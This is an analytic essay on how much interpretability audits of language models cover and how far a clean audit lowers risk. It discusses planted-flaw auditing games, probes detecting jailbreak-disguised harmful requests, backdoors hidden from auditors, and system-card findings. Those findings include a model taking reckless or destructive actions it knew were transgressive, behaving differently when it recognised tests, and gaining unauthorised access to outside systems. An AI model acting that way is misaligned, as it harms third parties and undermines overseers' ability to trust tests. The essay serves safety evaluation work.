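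A mechanism may also have several components, and then the chance of finding it differs from the chance of covering any one of them. Suppose it has five, and the auditors have a 60% chance of covering each, independently of the others. If seeing any one component is enough to reveal the mechanism, the auditors have a 99% chance of finding it. If they need to see all five, the chance is 8%. In practice, coverage of the components is unlikely to be independent, because an SAE will probably miss every component of a mechanism that rarely becomes active.

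### Measuring detection with planted flaws

Auditors can test an audit instead of guessing how much it covers. Someone plants a flaw in a model without telling the auditors what it is, then sees whether they find it. In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Dario Amodei describes such an exercise at Anthropic, the company he runs. A "red team" gave a model a flaw, such as a tendency to exploit a loophole in a task, and several "blue teams" tried to find it. More than one succeeded, some with the help of interpretability tools.

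Showing that $d$ is high takes many such trials. If auditors find ten planted flaws out of ten, the lower 95% confidence limit on $d$ is only 74%. They would have to find 59 out of 59 to raise that limit to 95%.

Planted flaws may also be easier to find than natural ones, because training a model on a narrow set of examples tends to leave traces in its activations even on unrelated text. Finding them also doesn't always require looking inside the model. Sam Marks, a researcher who has worked on such auditing games, reported that searching the training data by meaning was a good alternative. Even so, a detection rate on planted flaws is much closer to the formula's required input than any figure for explained variance.

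### Ruling out harm by listing every feature

In 2022, Elhage and colleagues proposed a more ambitious way to gain assurance that a model is safe. If researchers could list every feature in a model, they could make claims about all of them and so begin to show that certain harmful circuits don't exist. The list would also help with problems nobody had thought of, because it would leave no part of the network's behaviour unexamined.

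We can't expect to find no feature for deception in a model that understands the world, because such a model has to represent deception, just as a person has to in order to follow a crime novel. Elhage and colleagues therefore suggest the subtler claim that no feature related to deceptive behaviour takes part in certain circuits. They also want explanations that hold on all inputs, including unfamiliar ones, and doubt that understanding a model on a narrow range of text will be enough.

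A single exception disproves a claim about every feature, so this approach needs almost complete coverage. Amodei wrote in 2025 that Anthropic had found over 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, and that even a small model may have a billion or more. That would be about 3% coverage, although the billion is a guess and some of the 30 million may not be real features. Even a complete list would leave possible interactions to check, and 30 million features alone form about 450 trillion pairs.

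Amodei set a different goal for Anthropic, that by 2027 interpretability should "reliably detect most model problems". This is a target for $d$, so it doesn't require a full list of features. His main reason for looking inside models is that their outward behaviour is poor evidence when the problem is deception, and he compares relying on it to asking someone whether they are a terrorist.

Meeting the goal of reliably detecting most problems would help less than it may seem to. If "most" means 60% of problems and "reliably" means 95% of the time, then $d$, the chance that an audit detects an existing problem, is 0.57, and a clean audit lowers a 10% risk to 4.6%. In the longer term, Amodei hopes for something like a brain scan that has a high probability of identifying a wide range of problems. If such a scan had a $d$ of 0.95, a clean result would lower the same 10% risk to about 0.6%. In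 2025 he said he would bet strongly on interpretability becoming a reliable way to diagnose problems within five to ten years, but he worried that very powerful AI might arrive first.

Marks doubts that exhaustive, highly accurate interpretability would be much more valuable than a vague, approximate kind. If he is right, partial methods should already be useful for something, which researchers can test.

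### Interpretability as one layer among several

Nanda once believed that interpretability was the realistic path to highly reliable safeguards. He changed his mind because its problems seemed to him as fundamental as the problems with testing a model's behaviour. Current tools miss things, nobody has a list of the true features to check them against, and it is very hard to prove that something is absent from a model. He asks whether one would need to understand 90%, 99% or 99.99% of a model before ruling out deception, and thinks current methods are far from reaching any of these levels. He is more hopeful about using interpretability to show that a model does have a problem.

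He therefore wants several imperfect safeguards that fail in different ways, which he called "a portfolio of different things" in his 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation. The benefit depends on whether the safeguards miss the same problems. Two independent checks that each have a $d$ of 0.48 lower a 10% risk to 2.9%. If the second check misses everything the first missed, the risk stays at 5.5%.

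A weak examination of a model's internals adds little to behavioural tests. Suppose the tests would catch half of all harmful mechanisms, so that passing them lowers the risk from 10% to 5.3%. Passing an independent examination of the internals with a $d$ of 0.12 then lowers it only to 4.7%. The examination would lower the risk more if it caught mainly the deceptive models that behave well in tests.

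Google DeepMind's experiments with SAEs made Nanda's team less optimistic that SAEs could provide a strong layer of defense. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers to detect harmful requests from the activations of Gemma 2 9B. They disguised some requests with jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting around a model's refusals, and tested the classifiers on new datasets with jailbreaks absent from training.

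Given one harmful and one harmless prompt, an ordinary linear probe on the whole activation scored the harmful one higher more than 99.9% of the time, even on the new datasets. Probes that used a single SAE latent did worse. Probes that used several latents did nearly as well as the linear probe on familiar prompts, but their performance fell more on unfamiliar ones. The team had expected them to hold up better there, because a classifier built from a few meaningful concepts should be less likely to rely on accidental patterns in its training data.

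They also trained probes on the SAE's reconstruction of each activation instead of the original. With one set of SAEs, the probes' score fell by only 0.0018 on familiar prompts but by 0.048 on unfamiliar ones, about 27 times as much. The information the SAEs lost evidently mattered far more on the unfamiliar prompts. An auditor who tested only familiar prompts would have thought the effect of the reconstruction error negligible.

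Smith and colleagues said that these results were disheartening but not enough by themselves to change direction. They gave SAEs lower priority because other groups had found similar failures in other tasks, and because they thought such a large advance should have produced more clear successes. Marks thought they drew the wrong lesson. He argued that even an SAE that split activations perfectly into human concepts might not produce better classifiers, so the experiment provides little evidence about whether SAEs find the right features. He has a point about the features, but a safety team that wants to detect harmful requests should still use the linear probe.

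Nanda explained in a talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, that by December 2025 his team had stopped pursuing complete understanding and was instead testing its methods on measurable tasks connected to specific safety goals. One of his examples came from Anthropic's study of whether a Claude Sonnet model detected that it was being tested, in which adding a vector to the activations worked better than more complex methods.

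### Detectors for problems nobody has thought of

The success of the linear probe suggests that average coverage is irrelevant to detecting a particular problem. Someone who wants to know whether a model is processing a harmful request only needs labelled examples and a detector that works. They don't need to understand the other features, or even know how the model represents harm. For this one problem, $d$ could be close to 1.

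The reply is right about problems for which people have examples. Suppose that 70% of the 10% risk comes from anticipated problems, and that detectors catch 99% of those. A clean result then lowers the risk to 3.3%, compared with 5.5% for the audit with 60% coverage. But nearly all of the remaining risk comes from unanticipated problems, so even perfect detectors for the known ones would lower it only to 3.2%.

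SAEs may be more useful for finding concepts that researchers did not anticipate. In *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknown Concepts*, Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) point out that the negative results for SAEs come from tasks where researchers choose the concept in advance, such as detecting whether a text mentions dogs, while the positive results come from tasks where researchers want to find out which concepts matter, such as what makes people click on a headline.

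Smith and colleagues looked for the SAE latents that best separated harmful from harmless requests, and one of the best seemed to respond to question marks. Only the harmless set contained questions, so a classifier could have scored well by using punctuation. Nobody had thought to check for this, although the team believed they could have found such flaws without SAEs, given more time.

These cases are easier than an audit for unknown dangers. The researchers didn't know which concept they would find, but they knew what it had to explain, whether that was clicks on a headline or the difference between two sets of prompts. Auditors looking for an unknown danger may have no such target, so they could list millions of latents and still not know which ones to worry about.

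Some problems are easy to name but hard to collect examples of. Marks mentions the difference between a model that says what it believes and one that says what the user believes. Both give the same answer when the user is right, and when the user is wrong, whoever labels the examples may make the same mistake. A conventional detector would struggle with this problem because its training data wouldn't separate the two mechanisms. Marks thinks interpretability could help most in cases like this, and attributes only about 35% of its expected value to finding problems that nobody anticipated.

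### What system cards infer from internal evidence

Developers publish a system card describing each major model's abilities and risks. Anthropic's 2026 cards use evidence from inside the models in several ways.

In the June card for Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic reported that the model sometimes took reckless or destructive actions in pursuit of a user's goals, and that interpretability analyses indicated it was "aware that these actions are transgressive". Low coverage doesn't undermine this finding, because it concerns something the researchers did see. But the finding does depend on whether they interpreted the activations correctly.

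Coverage matters more when researchers report finding little or nothing. In November, Anthropic scored the transcripts of its automated behavioural audits of Claude Mythos 5.2 for evaluation awareness, which here means that the model treats a situation as a test and this affects what it does. An investigator with interpretability tools reviewed each transcript, and a judge scored it from 1 to 10. cheema (2026) reports in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that 43% of the transcripts scored 6 or higher, up from 36% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 32% for Claude Opus 5.

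A score of 1 means that the state is "absent from the readouts", though it could still be present in the model. The 43% is a share of transcripts, and the true share could be higher if the tools miss some cases. cheema mainly complains that the card gives little or no estimate of how much the model's awareness of being tested changes its behaviour. Without that estimate, it is hard to know how far to trust behavioural tests that the model passed while treating them as tests.

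A description of the tools can sometimes show how much of a network they cover. For Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic described in a system card earlier in the year, researchers used an SAE with latents for concepts such as "strategic manipulation" and "avoiding suspicion". According to *White-Box Interpretability*, an online summary of these methods, they trained it on one layer, about two thirds of the way through the network, using a snapshot from late in the model's training. This SAE could have missed a mechanism that operated in other layers or developed after the snapshot.

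Anthropic bases its overall judgment on more than internal evidence. Its *Risk Report* (August 2026) concludes that severe, unnoticed misalignment affecting a model's behaviour generally is "very unlikely". It gives four grounds: experience with earlier models, experience with training processes designed to produce misalignment, the way these particular models were trained, and the alignment assessment. Each ground alone supports only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". Together they justify a stronger conclusion to the extent that they wouldn't all fail for the same reason. The report lists two limitations, among others: evaluation awareness may be more common than Anthropic believes, and misalignment confined to particular contexts may be harder to find than expected. Either would mean that $d$ is lower than it seems.

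In September, the system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 described the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "low rather than very low". Anthropic attributed the change to greater uncertainty after incidents in which models misbehaved during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 5.5, dated 22 September 2026, kept the rating at "low".

The search for those incidents is itself an example of incomplete coverage. Anthropic had scanned about 141,000 transcripts of tests in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet, and found three cases of unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. But the AI agent that gathered the transcripts had missed a set from other tests with internet access. Staff noticed the missing set in August, while collecting transcripts for the outside evaluator METR, and found a fourth incident in it. Coverage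 calculated from the original list would have been 100%, because the list didn't include the missing set.

None of these figures is a share of a model's internals. Barez and colleagues recommend that every such analysis state what fraction of the behaviours, features or computations it examined, which tools it used, and what limitations those tools have. They would replace "no deception circuit exists" with a claim such as "no deception circuit was found" among the nodes and connections in the top 10% by attribution score. They also warn that a mechanism missing from a replacement model may still be in the original.

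This advice would stop readers from mistaking a partial search for a complete one, but they would still have to guess how likely a deception circuit is to be among the top 10%. A system card could help by also reporting how many planted flaws the same auditors found and missed with the same tools.

### Neutral, proportional and worst-case treatments

Until such figures exist, anyone who uses an audit has to make an assumption about the unexplained part of the network. They can treat it as neutral and judge the model only by the explained part. They can treat it as proportionally risky, so that the unexplained 40% of the network contains 40% of the danger. Or they can assume the worst, that any harmful mechanism is in the unexplained part. The table applies each assumption to the earlier example, with a prior risk of 10%, average coverage of 60%, and auditors who recognise 80% of the harmful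 mechanisms in the part they cover.

| Treatment of the remainder | Assumed coverage of harmful mechanisms | Chance of detection | Risk after a clean audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 100% | 0.80 | 2.2% |
| Proportional | 60% | 0.48 | 5.5% |
| Worst-case | 0% | 0 | 10% |

Whether the choice among the three treatments matters depends on the stakes. Suppose that releasing a model with a harmful mechanism would do 15 times as much harm as releasing a safe one would do good. Release is then worthwhile on average only if the risk is below 1 in 16, or about 6.3%. The risk is below that threshold under the neutral and proportional treatments but not under the worst-case treatment. If the harm were only five times the benefit, release would be worthwhile even without an audit. If it were 200 times, the risk would have to be below 0.5%, and this audit could not justify release under any of the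 three treatments.

Treating the unexplained remainder as neutral suits decisions that concern only the explained part, or that people can easily reverse. For example, Smith and colleagues didn't need to know what their SAEs had missed before removing the difference in punctuation from their data. The neutral treatment is hard to defend for a decision about release, because the decision would be the same whether the auditors covered 60% of the network or 6%.

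It is reasonable to assume that the risk from the unexplained remainder is proportional to its size when the concern is accidental flaws, such as reliance on misleading patterns in the training data, and there is no particular reason to expect more of them there than elsewhere. This assumption suits decisions whose mistakes people can notice and correct, such as a limited release with monitoring, or how to divide an audit budget between layers. The remainder's size should be measured by its share of the effect on the model's output, not its share of the variance.

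Someone who doubts the proportional figure can use an average. If coverage of harmful mechanisms is equally likely to be 60% or 15%, then $d$ averages 0.30 and the risk after a clean audit is 7.2%. That reverses the decision in the example where the harm is 15 times the benefit.

Assuming the worst about the unexplained part of a network makes sense when a decision can't be undone, or when someone or something may have hidden a harmful mechanism. An attacker who plants a backdoor will put it where auditors are unlikely to look. A developer who keeps retraining a model until the interpretability tools stop finding problems may be left with problems the tools can't find. A clean audit is then no evidence of safety, and the case for release has to rest on other evidence, such as adversarial testing, or on limits to what the model can do.

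It would be too strict to assume in every decision that the unexplained part of a network is unsafe. Behavioural tests can't cover every prompt, so the same assumption about untested prompts would make those tests worthless too, and no developer could justify releasing a model. Barez and colleagues think developers should generally be free to deploy models that meet rigorously defined practical thresholds, without complete transparency, except in special cases such as high-stakes uses.

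The worst-case assumption about the remainder would be less severe if researchers could prove a limit on what the remainder can do, as Greenspan and colleagues hope to. They note that many low-variance directions seem to be irrelevant to how a network does a given task. A proof would have to identify which ones, because other low-variance directions can determine the model's answer.
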